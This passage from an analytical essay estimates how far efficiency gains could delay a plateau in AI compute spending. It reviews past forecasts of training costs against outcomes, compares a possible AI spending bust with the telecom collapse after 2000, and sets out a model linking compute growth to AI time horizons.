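Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spends 9.6% of its R&D compute budget on final training runs. If it raised that share to MiniMax's 22.6%, it could put 2.4 times as much compute into those runs on the same budget, which equals 2.5 years of growth at 1.4x per year. It could also move chips from serving users to training, but it would then lose revenue that helps pay for training.

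Giving the final run a larger share of the R&D budget overlaps with training for longer. Keeping the same chips on a training run for 8.6 months instead of 3.5 takes them away from experiments or the next model, so the extra compute comes out of the same budget. The final run's share starts at 9.6%, so the two changes together can raise its compute at most about tenfold.

Moving compute from experiments to training runs also has a larger drawback than the other gains. Developers use experiments to find better training methods, so a company that cuts them gets larger runs now but makes less algorithmic progress later. The published trend in training compute would not show that lost progress.

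### How much would remain at a plateau

The years of delay from each gain can be added together if the gains are independent. Longer training runs and a larger share of compute for training are alternatives here because they use the same compute, so their delays can't be added.

| Gain | Factor | Years at 1.4x | Years at 1.49x |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia's margin disappears, Nesov's upper estimate | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
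| Nvidia's margin disappears, Bernstein's cost shares | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| 4-bit numbers double the speed of the whole run | 2.0 | 2.1 | 1.7 |
| 4-bit numbers double the speed of half the run | 1.33 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Utilization rises from 40% to 75% | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.6 |
| Utilization rises from 30% to 40% | 1.33 | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Runs lengthen from 3.5 to 8.6 months | 2.5 | 2.7 | 2.3 |
| Final runs rise from 9.6% to 22.6% of R&D compute | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.1 |

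The lower estimates for margins, number formats and utilization together equal about 2.7 years of growth at 1.4x per year. Moving compute into training raises the total to 5.3 years, which would shorten Nesov's wait from 22.6 years to about 17.

These totals assume that developers have used none of the gains before spending levels off, but some developers have already started using them. Patel and colleagues calculate that OpenAI saved about 30% on its Nvidia chips because it could threaten to buy TPUs, and they think Nvidia prefers to make such concessions by investing in its customers rather than lowering prices. Anthropic has arranged to buy or rent a million TPUs.

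A one-time gain that comes before spending plateaus leaves compute higher afterwards, but it adds to growth only before the plateau, so growth then falls more steeply. Nesov argued that if margins disappeared quickly, more of the growth would happen before 2029, and the contrast with the following decades would be greater.

A cut in Nvidia's margins may be the gain most likely to still be available when spending plateaus, because Nvidia has little reason to lower prices while chips are scarce. If demand levelled off, it would have a strong reason to lower them. According to Tom's Hardware, by October 2026 Nvidia had committed to buy $390 billion of supplies and manufacturing capacity, and it might have to sell chips cheaply to use them all.

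The gain from avoiding chip sellers' margins is also the easiest to count twice. Epoch AI's price-performance series values Google's chips near cost, so a shift towards them already counts as progress. If buyers raised the TPU v6e share of their chip spending from 5% to 30%, with the rest going to GB300s, measured price-performance would rise about 1.35x without any new technology. A forecaster who extends a trend containing such shifts and then adds a separate gain from in-house chips counts part of the improvement twice.

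Nesov had a broader version of this worry. He suspected that much of the long-run hardware trend consists of one-time improvements, such as the jump from tensor cores, and that people label a factor "one-time" when they happen to know about it. If the trend needs a new gain of this kind every few years, cheaper chips may only help keep growth at 1.4x, without delaying the slowdown. This concern does not apply to number formats, utilization, run length and the share of compute given to training, because Epoch AI's series measures none of them. Counting only those four, with the lower estimates and the larger training share, reduces the delay from 5.3 years to about 4.3.

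## Published forecasts of when spending will stop rising

Since 2018, several researchers have estimated when developers would run out of money for larger training runs. Most took the cost of the largest run, chose a limit on what anyone would pay, and projected when rising costs would reach it. Some of those dates have now passed. The dates refer to budgets, although some forecasters used them to estimate what AI systems would be able to do.

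Checking these forecasts requires a figure for what the largest runs cost. Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) charges each run for the part of the hardware's life that it uses up, and assumes that developers replace hardware after two years. On Nesov's price of $45,000 for 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP per second and 40% utilization, a dollar then buys:

10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 63 million seconds ÷ 45,000 ≈ 5.6 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP

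Training Grok 4 with about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP would have cost roughly $0.9 billion in 2025, or half that if the hardware lasts four years.

### Forecasts made from 2018 to 2024

OpenAI's "AI and Compute" (2018) found that the compute used in the largest AI experiments had doubled every three to four months since 2012. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, asked how long anyone could pay for this growth. Compute was growing about tenfold a year, while the price of a computation took 4 to 12 years to fall tenfold. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years, starting from about $10 million for DeepMind's Go-playing system AlphaGo Zero.

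Carey set one ceiling for companies and another for governments:

- A company could spend $20 billion on one experiment, about the annual research budget of Amazon or Google. The trend would reach this in 2022 or early 2023.
- The US government could spend $200 billion, or 1% of GDP, based on the Manhattan Project and the Apollo program. The trend would reach this in 2023 or 2024.

Carey allowed another three to four years in case specialized chips made computing a thousand times cheaper, so the trend in training compute could last until 2028 at the latest. OpenAI's Greg Brockman had told a congressional committee that he expected the trend to continue for five years on existing technology, which Carey called a bold prediction.

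The trend ended long before costs reached either ceiling. GPT-4 used about 130 times as much compute as AlphaGo Zero had roughly five years earlier, but at OpenAI's rate it would have used more than 100,000 times as much. Carey was right that the trend could not last, and Brockman's forecast failed. But spending kept rising, though more slowly. From AlphaGo Zero to Grok 4, the cost of the largest run rose a little under 2x a year, compared with the 5x to 8x that Carey's figures implied.

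Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on AI timelines, known as Bio Anchors, assumed that spending growth would slow. In her central case, the most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would then double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's GDP in the early 2040s. Her 2025 figure is close to the estimated cost of Grok 4. But her later growth rate of about 1.4x a year already looks low, since OpenAI planned to triple its compute spending in 2026. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective from February 2026, reports that both Cotra and Tom Davidson, who built a related model, underestimated growth in effective compute, which includes gains from better training methods as well as added compute.

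Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser re-examined OpenAI's trend in *AI and Compute*, a 2022 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated that, if it continued, training one model would cost as much as US GDP by June 2026, or by May 2027 even if computing power per dollar doubled every two years. They also estimated that by the end of 2025 a single model would need every GPU in every data center for three years.

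These dates showed that the trend could not continue. CSET suspected that a slowdown had already begun, and GPT-3 and later models had indeed fallen below the trend line.

Lohn and Musser were less accurate about what companies would pay. They estimated that a model with 100 trillion parameters would need 83,000 GPUs for a year and cost over $2 billion, a price they considered "well within the budgetary capacity of a nation-state". Less than three years later, xAI had about 100,000 faster chips at one site. Lohn and Musser also expected developers to put more effort into adapting existing models for sale. Developers did, but revenue from those products helped pay for more computing power.

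Epoch AI's 2023 study estimated the cost of 124 training runs and forecast when one would cost $233 billion, or 1% of 2021 US GDP. If costs kept growing at their average rate of 3.1x a year, this would happen in 2032. The study's best guess was 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062, because costs for the largest models had grown only about 1.6x a year and the author expected growth to slow. Epoch AI now estimates that costs are growing 3.5x a year. If that rate continued from Grok 4, a run would cost $233 billion by about the end of 2029.

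Lennart Heim of the Centre for the Governance of AI similarly warned in 2023 that the hardware for one frontier model could theoretically cost more than US GDP around the mid-2030s, according to Fortune (2024). At the current growth rate, the cost would still pass US GDP by about 2034, but this shows only that growth must slow before then.

Another informal forecast, made before GPT-5's release, gave a 33% chance that growth in the number of training chips would slow significantly right after it. Its author argued that the next tenfold increase would need a data center of 1 to 2.5 gigawatts, which did not yet exist and would take years to build. Amazon's New Carlisle site passed 1 gigawatt in 2026. GPT-5 probably used less compute than GPT-4.5, so the forecast was also wrong about how large GPT-5 would be.

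Forecasts of total investment were also too low. In *The tension between exploding AI investment costs and slow productivity growth*, a paper for the think tank Bruegel, Martens (2024) warned of a possible "economic winter" for AI and expected that AI hardware infrastructure could cost more than $1 trillion by the mid-2030s. Annual AI capex approached that amount in 2026.

| Forecast | Made | Threshold | Predicted date | Position in November 2026 |
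|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carey, companies | 2018 | $20 billion for one run | 2022–2023 | date passed; largest known run cost about $0.9 billion |
| Carey, US government | 2018 | $200 billion for one run | 2023–2024 | date passed; no known run close to this cost |
| Cotra | 2020 | 1% of the largest economy's GDP for one run | early 2040s | 2025 cost about right; later growth looks too low |
| CSET | 2022 | US GDP for one run | June 2026 to May 2027 | trend broke years earlier |
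| Epoch AI, trend | 2023 | $233 billion for one run | 2032 | costs growing slightly faster |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 2023 | $233 billion for one run | 2040 | costs growing much faster |
| Heim | 2023 | US GDP for one run | mid-2030s | still possible on current growth |
| Martens | 2024 | $1 trillion for AI hardware infrastructure | mid-2030s | annual capex near this level |

### Why past projects were a poor guide

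No known training run has cost anywhere near 1% of US GDP, but total investment in AI has passed 1%. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts 2026 spending on computing clusters by the largest US technology companies at about $670 billion, or 2% of US GDP. Amazon alone planned $220 billion of capital spending. That is more than Carey thought the US government could spend on one experiment, although much of it pays for other things.

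Carey's $20 billion ceiling for companies has held up less well. On Nesov's figures, the training system planned for OpenAI in Abilene exceeds it, at $22–28 billion. A 3.5-month run would use about 15% of the hardware's two-year life, however, so the run itself would cost only $3–4 billion.

The ceiling based on historical projects is also less definite than the 1% figure suggests. According to Carey's source, the Manhattan Project's total cost over three years was nearly 1% of US GDP in 1945, or about a third of a percent per year on average. NASA's budget peaked at about 0.55% of GDP in 1966. But US spending on nuclear weapons was around 4.5% of GDP for several years after the war, according to Carey's notes. A government ceiling based on that program would be more than four times as high.

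Adjusted for inflation, the Manhattan Project cost about $36 billion and Apollo $250–300 billion, both much less in absolute terms than the AI boom. TechRadar cites a Reuters estimate that investors have put nearly $1.6 trillion into AI since 2013.

Governments paid for both projects without expecting to earn the money back. AI developers had little revenue in 2018, so a large company's research budget was a reasonable guide to what they could afford. That stopped being true as their revenue grew. Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to $30 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, so it could afford to rent far more computing power.

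The forecasters also had difficulty with the growth rate. CSET pointed out that even large errors in its estimate of chip supply hardly changed its dates, because a trend that grows more than tenfold a year passes a ceiling ten times higher within another year. The dates are far more sensitive to changes in the growth rate. Costs rise from $10 million to $20 billion in less than four years if they grow 7.7x a year, the upper end of Carey's range, but take 13 years at 1.8x a year.

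Forecasters misjudged growth, which led to errors in both directions. Carey and CSET extended a trend that soon ended, so their dates were too early. Cotra and Epoch AI expected growth to slow sharply, and costs may reach the thresholds they set much sooner than they predicted. These errors are a reason to distrust precise dates, but they do not show that forecasters always expect a plateau too soon.

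### How many doublings remain

The earlier forecasts started far below their ceilings. In Carey's trend, spending had to double 11 times to get from $10 million to $20 billion. Total AI investment has much less room to grow. Epoch AI expected capex to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, which it put at almost 1% of world output and 3% of US GDP.

If world output is about $100 trillion, the number of doublings left before AI capex reaches a share s of it is:

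doublings = log<sub>2</sub>(s × $100 trillion ÷ $1 trillion)

The table shows the result for shares of 5% and 10%, and the time needed at different rates of spending growth. A rate of 1.4x is close to the lowest outside forecast for 2027, and 1.7x is the recent trend. Spending would have to grow 2.7x a year for chip supply alone to keep compute growing 4x a year.

| Share of world output | Capex a year | Doublings from $1 trillion | Years at 1.4x | Years at 1.7x | Years at 2.7x |
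|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $5 trillion | 2.3 | 4.8 | 3.0 | 1.6 |
| 10% | $10 trillion | 3.3 | 6.8 | 4.3 | 2.3 |

On the recent trend, capex would reach 5% of world output in about 2029 and 10% in early 2031. Reaching 5% would take 2.3 doublings. Spending on AI chips grew as much in proportion between 2023 and 2025, from $39 billion to $196 billion, but the same proportional growth from today's capex would add $4 trillion a year.

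The result depends little on the size of the world economy. If $1 trillion is only 0.85% of output, each threshold is about a quarter of a doubling further away. Economic growth of 3% a year would delay reaching the thresholds by between a few weeks and eight months.

Neither 5% nor 10% of world output is a known limit on AI spending. The world invests roughly a quarter of its output in everything from housing to factories and roads. At 10% of output, AI would take about two fifths of that investment, unless people consumed less or total output grew much faster. AI could itself cause faster growth. If world output grew 20% a year and AI spending kept to its recent trend, spending would reach 5% of output after about 4.6 years instead of three.

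This calculation estimates a limit on total investment, not on the cost of a training run. A $1 billion run is about 0.1% of annual AI capex, so developers could spend more on training for some years after total capex levels off. They would have to take computing power from other uses, including services that earn revenue.

### Estimates for the late 2020s

The forecasts that remain open put a slowdown in the next few years, but each attaches a condition.

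Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028* forecasts that spending will stop rising between 2027 and 2029, unless AI has become a transformative commercial success by then. He considered a $770 billion system out of reach for 2030. A single developer would have to spend slightly more on that system than Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta together planned for capital expenditure in 2026, so the recent rise in investment has not refuted his limit.

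Nesov's limit is also compatible with the run of 2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP that Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030?* describes as feasible by the end of the decade, even if spending on the largest system stops rising in 2028. Nesov estimated that a $140 billion system in 2028 could train a model with about 5 × 10<sup>28</sup> FLOP. The same money would buy a system about twice as fast in 2030. If developers also ran it for eight months instead of 3.5, they would reach about 2.2 × 10<sup>29</sup> FLOP.

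In a May 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, Josh You gave no year for a spending plateau. He expected the slowdown at the leading developers in "the next few years", unless economic growth accelerates dramatically. He also warned that rapid capex growth might not continue beyond 2026, since capex already consumed most of the leading hyperscalers' operating profits.

The AI Futures Project, which published AI 2027, assumed a limit on wafer supply after 2027 but no ceiling on spending. In its compute forecast, Dean projected that spending on AI data centers would rise from $400 billion in 2025 to $600 billion in 2026 and $1 trillion in 2027. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide data-center spending at almost $1 trillion in 2026, so investment appears to be about a year ahead of Dean's forecast, although the two totals may not cover the same costs. Dean also expected developers to earn tens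 of billions of dollars a year from their models, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since reached that level.

OpenAI's internal forecast of its data-center capacity also shows no plateau through 2027. The forecast is a plan that depends on investors, customers and suppliers providing the money and the data centers.

| Forecast | Made | Assumed limit | Date of slowdown | Condition | Outcome so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
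| Nesov | May 2025 | $140 billion system plausible, $770 billion not | 2027–2029 | no transformative commercial success | not yet due; budgets still rising |
| Dean | April 2025 | wafer supply, no spending ceiling | after 2027 | developers' revenue keeps growing | spending about a year ahead |
| You | May 2026 | developers' share of compute, then capex | next few years | no dramatic acceleration of economic growth | not yet due |
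| OpenAI | before May 2026 | none | no plateau through 2027 | funding and capacity arrive | not yet due |

Most forecasts from the second half of 2026 cover only the year ahead. Those from Fitzgerald and Bank of America imply that capex will keep growing in 2027, but more slowly. Oracle plans to cut its capex starting in June 2028, which is within Nesov's window, but the company is too small and too indebted to represent the industry. A similar plan from Amazon, Alphabet or Microsoft would be much stronger evidence that the industry's spending was about to level off.

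## Whether the slowdown would be gradual or abrupt

Growth in AI spending could slow a little each year until spending levels off. Spending could also keep rising fast until investors cut it sharply, in which case some companies building data centers would fail and spending would drop well below its peak.

### Stepwise investment and longer lead times

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho argued in a September 2025 article for Epoch AI that the slowdown would be gradual because returns are uncertain. Expanding a $1 billion cluster a thousandfold, for example, would cost about $1 trillion, and an investor who had overestimated demand could lose most of it. An investor who expands tenfold at a time has spent about $10 billion when the first results arrive, and can stop there. Edelman and Ho therefore expect investors to fund one expansion, then see what the resulting models earn once deployed before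 deciding on the next.

The waits between steps get longer because larger projects have longer lead times (the time between deciding to build computing capacity and using it). Developers can rent small numbers of chips within days, but the largest investments would require new chip factories.

| Main constraint | Developer's investment | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Renting chips | under $30 million | close to zero |
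| Buying chips | $30 million to $1 billion | about 6 months |
| Building a data center | $3 billion | 1–2 years |
| Building a very large data center or power plant | $10–30 billion | 2–3 years |
| Upgrading a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Building a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4–5 years |

Lead times grow by four to five years between $30 million and $300 billion, or roughly a year per tenfold increase.

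Edelman and Ho estimated that OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and that this stock was growing 2.2x a year. At that pace it would reach $1 trillion in:

log(1,000 ÷ 15) ÷ log(2.2) ≈ 5.3 years

That is around the end of 2030. They expect longer lead times to delay the trillion-dollar cluster until about 2035.

A simple calculation shows how the delays accumulate. At 2.2x a year, a tenfold increase takes 2.9 years. Suppose longer lead times add one year to the first tenfold step, two years to the second and three to the third:

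- Going from $15 billion to $150 billion takes 3.9 years, which is growth of 1.8x a year.
- Going from $150 billion to $1.5 trillion takes 4.9 years, or 1.6x a year.
- Another tenfold increase takes 5.9 years, or 1.5x a year.

On this schedule, OpenAI reaches $1 trillion in the second half of 2033, more than a year before Edelman and Ho's date. Adding the whole lead time of a trillion-dollar project, about five years, to 2030 gives a date closer to theirs, but it would count part of the delay twice, because OpenAI's growth of 2.2x a year already reflected the lead times for projects of its size.

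Edelman and Ho also give two figures for how much lead times increase with each tenfold step. Their best guess is a year, but in discussing the uncertainty they write that the increase might be "4 months instead of 8 months". The calculation above gives the second half of 2032 with 8 months per step and late 2031 with 4 months.

Even if the cluster is delayed until 2035, the value of OpenAI's compute would grow by nearly 1.6x a year on average. If chip performance per dollar improved 1.4x a year, its computing power would grow about 2.2x a year, well above the rate that would remain after spending plateaued. Growth in training compute could slow later than growth in total compute, because developers could give training a larger share of the total. Edelman and Ho thought this could keep training compute growing 5x a year for another one to two years.

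### Build times in 2026

Edelman and Ho raised several objections to their own argument, though they still did not expect lead times to fall enough to prevent a slowdown. Investors would not need to wait for deployment if better tests let them predict a model's economic value. Lead times can also shrink. For example, xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, although a project of that size typically takes up to two years. Builders can apply for permits before they have secured funding, and a government could pay to speed up construction.

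Build times measured since then are somewhat shorter than Edelman and Ho assumed. Epoch AI now estimates that a gigawatt-scale data center takes 2.1 years to build. It earlier estimated the cost of such a site at about $44 billion, which is above the class for which Edelman and Ho gave two to three years. They expected Meta's Hyperion site to take four to five years and open in late 2029 or 2030. Epoch AI's record of the site begins in December 2024, and Epoch AI projects that the site will have 3.7 million H100-equivalents by January 2028, about three years later.

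xAI's two sites fit the original rule better. Colossus 1 started with about 100,000 H100s. Epoch AI's record of Colossus 2 begins in February 2025, and in June 2026 it expected the site to reach 1.1 million H100-equivalents that July, after 16 months. Eleven times the computing power therefore took about a year longer. But xAI had 280,000 H100-equivalents running at Colossus 2 within eight months, so it did not have to wait for the full site before using it.

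Epoch AI measures build times from the first visible land clearing or construction, so they leave out any earlier lead time spent on financing, permits and power. In a survey of 400 industry professionals by the project management company Turner & Townsend, more than half said that connecting to a utility network typically takes one to two years, and nearly a third said it takes more than two, according to UA.News' *US data center construction costs rose 13% in 2026*.

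Failed projects also distort the averages. *Data Center Construction Trends* (2026), a study of 138 projects by the satellite-data company SynMax, found that build times had shortened by five months, but only for projects that broke ground.

Many sites are months late. Crusoe, which is building OpenAI's Abilene site, planned to finish the third and fourth buildings in March 2026, but they were not running in June, according to Cleanview's *OpenAI's Stargate Data Centers Are Taking Longer and Costing More*. Epoch AI moved its date for the seventh and eighth buildings from July to November 2026, according to its *Changelog*. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* reports a wider estimate, based on SynMax data, that major projects would miss their deadlines by more than three months. The research firm SemiAnalysis rejects the stronger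 claim that half of the data centers due in 2026 are late, because it believes the forecasters took companies' announcements at face value.

The assumption that investors wait for returns has held up less well. Anthropic announced a $50 billion infrastructure plan in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind the plan. Investors arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue surged, lending against income they expected. They release the money for Anthropic's chips in about 16 stages, but these are tied to equipment deliveries rather than revenue growth.

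### How spending could collapse

Developers often have to buy computing power before they know how much customers will want (Axios, *AI's compute wars*, 2026). They earn less on each sale if they buy too much and lose customers to rivals if they buy too little. If all developers expect rapid growth, they order large amounts of capacity at the same time. If revenue then disappoints, they all have too much capacity and cut their next orders together.

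Debt can make such a cut deeper. Investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys Google's TPU chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom supports $30 billion of this debt. If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it would cover up to a reported $29 billion of the supported lenders' remaining losses. Google similarly backs the rent on data centers that Anthropic will use.

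These guarantees make the debt safer if one developer fails for reasons of its own. They protect lenders less if AI demand falls generally, because Broadcom's chip sales would drop just as it had to pay them. Other owners would probably be selling chips too, which would reduce what the lenders could recover. Google has far more income from other businesses, so its guarantee depends less on AI.

The shared bet on AI revenue is large. The research firm Gartner estimates that specialist cloud companies need $8.5 trillion in total revenue by 2030 to support their planned investments, according to Gerke's *Amerikas KI-Goldrausch verliert an Schwung*. AI providers, including the developers that rent from these companies, would earn at most $3.6 trillion over the same period. If Gartner is roughly right, many of these plans cannot recover their costs, whichever developer wins the most customers.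 However, companies may never carry out all of the plans, in which case they would need less revenue. Analysts at Bernstein considered only about 35% of planned US data-center projects credible, according to Hindustan Times' *America's $10 trillion AI data centre boom faces delays, rising costs*.

Nesov's long-slowdown scenario includes such a bust, with bankruptcies in the early 2030s followed by faster investment growth from a lower base. The scenario assumes that reasoning training fails to scale and that no other transformative advance arrives before 2045, and Nesov did not particularly expect it to come true. In the scenario, the budget for one training system rises from $140 billion in 2028 to $840 billion in 2050, or about 1.09x a year. If the budget first fell by half, to $70 billion in 2031, it would then have to grow 1.14x a year to reach $840 billion by 2050.

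### The telecom boom and bust

Telephone and internet companies went through such a collapse after 2000. They had spent nearly half a trillion dollars on networks between 1996 and 2001 and built up nearly $300 billion of debt, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Too Much, Too Soon for Telecom* (2002). Many of them shared the same belief about demand. The head of a North Carolina industry association told the Richmond Fed that officials were citing statistics that had the internet doubling every 90 days, and that capital was "readily available".

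Telecom carriers' spending on equipment rose 250% from 1997 to 2000, according to Light Reading's *Optical Oracle* (2001). That is about 1.5x a year, slightly slower than the hyperscalers' recent 1.7x. Two research firms, RHK and iSuppli, estimated how total capex changed after that. The iSuppli figures are derived from its estimate that capex would fall by 60%, or $62 billion, between 2000 and the end of 2003.

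| Estimate | 2000 | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RHK, fixed-line carriers in North America | $92 billion | $66 billion | $53 billion (forecast) | – |
| iSuppli, carriers | $103 billion | – | – | $41 billion |

Lightwave's *North American service-provider capital expenditures to rebound in 2003* (2002) gives the RHK figures, a fall of 28% in the first year and a forecast fall of 20% in the second. Lightwave's *Carriers' capital expenditures seen bottoming out by year's end* (2003) gives iSuppli's estimate, which is equivalent to a fall of 26% a year for three years. iSuppli also counted hundreds of bankruptcies.

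Carriers kept spending for some time after their business had weakened. In Lightwave's *Surviving the crunch in capital expenditures*, RHK's Melanie Swan explains that carriers realized in 2000 that growth was slowing but were locked into two- to three-year contracts to complete their networks. Revenue had peaked in 1998, two years before capex. Carriers finished most of the networks in 2001. Their capex that year was $77 billion according to the article but $66 billion according to an earlier RHK figure, so the size of the first year's fall is uncertain.

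Analysts also expected the recovery too soon. In early 2002, RHK forecast that capex would start rising again by early 2003 and reach about $80 billion by 2005. One of its directors, Robert MacLellan, had already called the earlier spending an "unsustainable $50 billion bubble", according to Compound Semiconductor's *RHK Sees Rebound In North American Service Provider Capital Expenditures In 2003*. In September 2003, iSuppli was still waiting for spending to reach its lowest point.

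The comparison with AI has limits. The largest hyperscalers have profitable businesses outside AI and still pay for most of their data centers from their own income, while the telecom industry's debt equaled about 60% of what it had spent. AI chips also become outdated within a few years, whereas fiber-optic cable can last for decades, so AI companies that want to stay competitive would have to resume buying sooner than the carriers did. The precedent is most relevant to specialist cloud companies, which have less other income and rely more on debt.

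### Why installed compute slows later than spending

A fall in spending would affect the world's installed compute gradually, because existing chips would keep working. Suppose companies add one unit of new capacity in the last year of a boom, and new capacity has grown 2.5x a year for a long time. They then added 0.4 units the year before and 0.16 the year before that. Installed compute is:

1 + 0.4 + 0.16 + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4) ≈ 1.67 units

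If spending then goes flat and price-performance grows 1.49x a year, companies add 1.49 units in the first year, 2.22 in the second and 3.31 in the third. These additions produce the growth rates given earlier, about 1.9x, 1.7x and 1.6x.

If spending halves instead, they add 0.745 units in the first year, a quarter less than in the last year of the boom, but installed compute still grows 1.45x. The table compares these cases with a gradual slowdown in spending growth and with a fall as deep as the one iSuppli estimated for telecom capex.

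| Spending after the boom | Growth in installed compute, year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boom continues | 2.50x | 2.50x | 2.50x | 15.6x |
| Grows 1.5x, then 1.3x, then 1.1x | 2.34x | 2.11x | 1.86x | 9.2x |
| Flat | 1.89x | 1.70x | 1.62x | 5.2x |
| Halves, then flat | 1.45x | 1.46x | 1.47x | 3.1x |
| Falls 60% over three years | 1.66x | 1.44x | 1.33x | 3.2x |

Even in the two collapses, the world would have about three times as much computing power after three years. Chip makers' sales, however, would fall as soon as spending did.

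The calculation assumes that nobody retires chips. This matters little at first, because chips sold five years before the end of the boom would provide only 1% as much computing power as those sold in its last year. In a bust, however, owners might switch off older chips whose rental income no longer covered electricity and maintenance, and bankrupt companies might leave sites unfinished.

The table also assumes that chips start working in the year companies pay for them. Longer construction times would delay the slowdown in computing power, and AI progress would probably slow even later. One commenter on *Slowdown After 2028* expected a lag of two to three years.

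### Evidence for each case in 2026

Long-term commitments make a gradual slowdown more likely, at least for the next year or two. Besides the five-year chip leases, Anthropic's arrangements include an initial ten-year lease for buildings at Lake Mariner, one of its data-center sites. Broadcom and the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone want to extend the same kind of chip financing to more than 20 gigawatts of projects through 2028. Alphabet alone had $924 billion of purchase commitments at the end of September 2026.

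Construction delays also spread spending over more years. Goldman Sachs estimates that companies may complete only half of planned data-center capacity in the near term, according to The Week's *Data centers*. Much of the missing capacity should arrive later, as long as customers still want the computing power. Companies have also taken over projects that others abandoned. OpenAI pulled out of an expansion at Abilene, as Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* notes, and Crusoe found a new customer, Microsoft, though it might not have found one in a general downturn.

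Other evidence suggests that spending by weaker companies could fall suddenly. CoreWeave's shares fell by almost a quarter in one week in October 2026, and the price of its debt also fell sharply. SoftBank's SB Energy and the data-center company Firmus delayed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI postponed a share sale. These companies need new capital to keep building, so a few bad months in financial markets could stop projects even if demand for computing stayed high.

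Delays can also turn into cancellations. Some contracts allow customers to leave if a data center opens late. First-time developers are building almost half of planned US capacity, and they may have too little money to survive losing a customer. Chip buyers could also end up with chips and nowhere to install them, which would give them reason to cut their next orders.

In a downturn, spending growth would most likely slow gradually at the profitable hyperscalers, while specialist cloud companies would make sudden cuts. The hyperscalers account for far more of the spending, so a 60% fall across the industry is less likely than it was in telecom. But their commitments would hold spending up only until existing contracts ran out. If they stopped signing new contracts in 2027, capex could stay high for another year or two and then drop quickly, as telecom capex did when the carriers finished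 their networks in 2001.

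## Models of what slower compute growth does to AI progress

AI systems will probably improve more slowly if training compute grows more slowly, but nobody has yet observed how a sharp fall in compute growth affects progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) presents the most direct model of the effect, in which progress slows in proportion to compute growth. The main objection is that AI systems could take over AI research and speed it up without more compute.

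Whitfill and colleagues measure progress by time horizon. An AI system's time horizon is the length of task it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. For example, a system with a two-hour horizon at 50% reliability completes about half of the tasks that take a professional two hours. METR, a research organization, estimates these horizons for software tasks. From 2019 to 2025, the best systems' horizon at 50% reliability doubled about every seven months.

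### From compute to time horizon

The model has two equations. The first makes the time horizon Y depend on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by algorithmic efficiency A:

Y = F(A × C)

If better methods let a developer reach the same result with a third of the compute, A triples. The second equation describes how developers improve A by running experiments, which use an amount of compute E:

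growth of A = constant × E<sup>λ</sup> ÷ A<sup>β</sup>

More experimental compute speeds up algorithmic progress. Progress slows as A rises, because researchers tend to find the easiest improvements first. The exponents λ and β set the strength of these two effects.

The result follows in three steps, with all growth rates on a logarithmic scale:

1. Let γ be the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%. The horizon then grows at γ × (growth of C + growth of A).
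2. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at the rate where the two effects cancel, which is (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.
3. If developers divide R&D compute between training and experiments in constant proportions, C and E both grow as fast as the total.

Putting these together gives:

growth of horizon = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of R&D compute

As long as γ, λ and β stay constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon.

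Whitfill and colleagues estimate γ at 0.454, so multiplying training compute by 10 multiplies the horizon by 2.8. For λ ÷ β they use an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for OpenAI. On a logarithmic scale, the horizon then grows 0.89 times as fast as R&D compute, which is close to OpenAI's record from 2018 to 2025, when the two grew at nearly the same rate.

In this model, slower compute growth slows AI progress in two ways, because developers have less compute for training and less for finding better methods. If R&D compute grows 4x a year, algorithmic efficiency grows about 3.7x and effective compute about 15x. If compute growth falls to 1.4x a year, algorithmic efficiency also grows about 1.4x, and effective compute grows 1.9x.

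The historical record is not enough to establish that compute caused the progress, because horizons and compute both grew at steady rates, and anything else that grew steadily over those years would fit just as well. The causal claim depends on the second equation, in which experimental compute is the only input to research. Whitfill and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption is open to dispute and that it rules out any acceleration from AI systems doing research.

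### The test on Llama and Qwen

If the model is right, the logarithm of the horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of training compute when methods stay the same. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, two model families whose different sizes were trained with nearly the same methods. They measured the Llama horizons directly on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred other horizons from benchmark scores.

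This gave 30 data points covering about four orders of magnitude of training compute. The researchers let each combination of model family and benchmark start at its own level but fitted a single slope to all of them. That slope explained 90.6% of the remaining variance.

The horizons of the largest models fell somewhat below the line, possibly because Meta trained all its Llama models on the same text, so the largest had too little data for its size. The researchers therefore replaced each model's actual compute with the least compute that could have reached the same prediction error. This raised the R-squared to 0.949.

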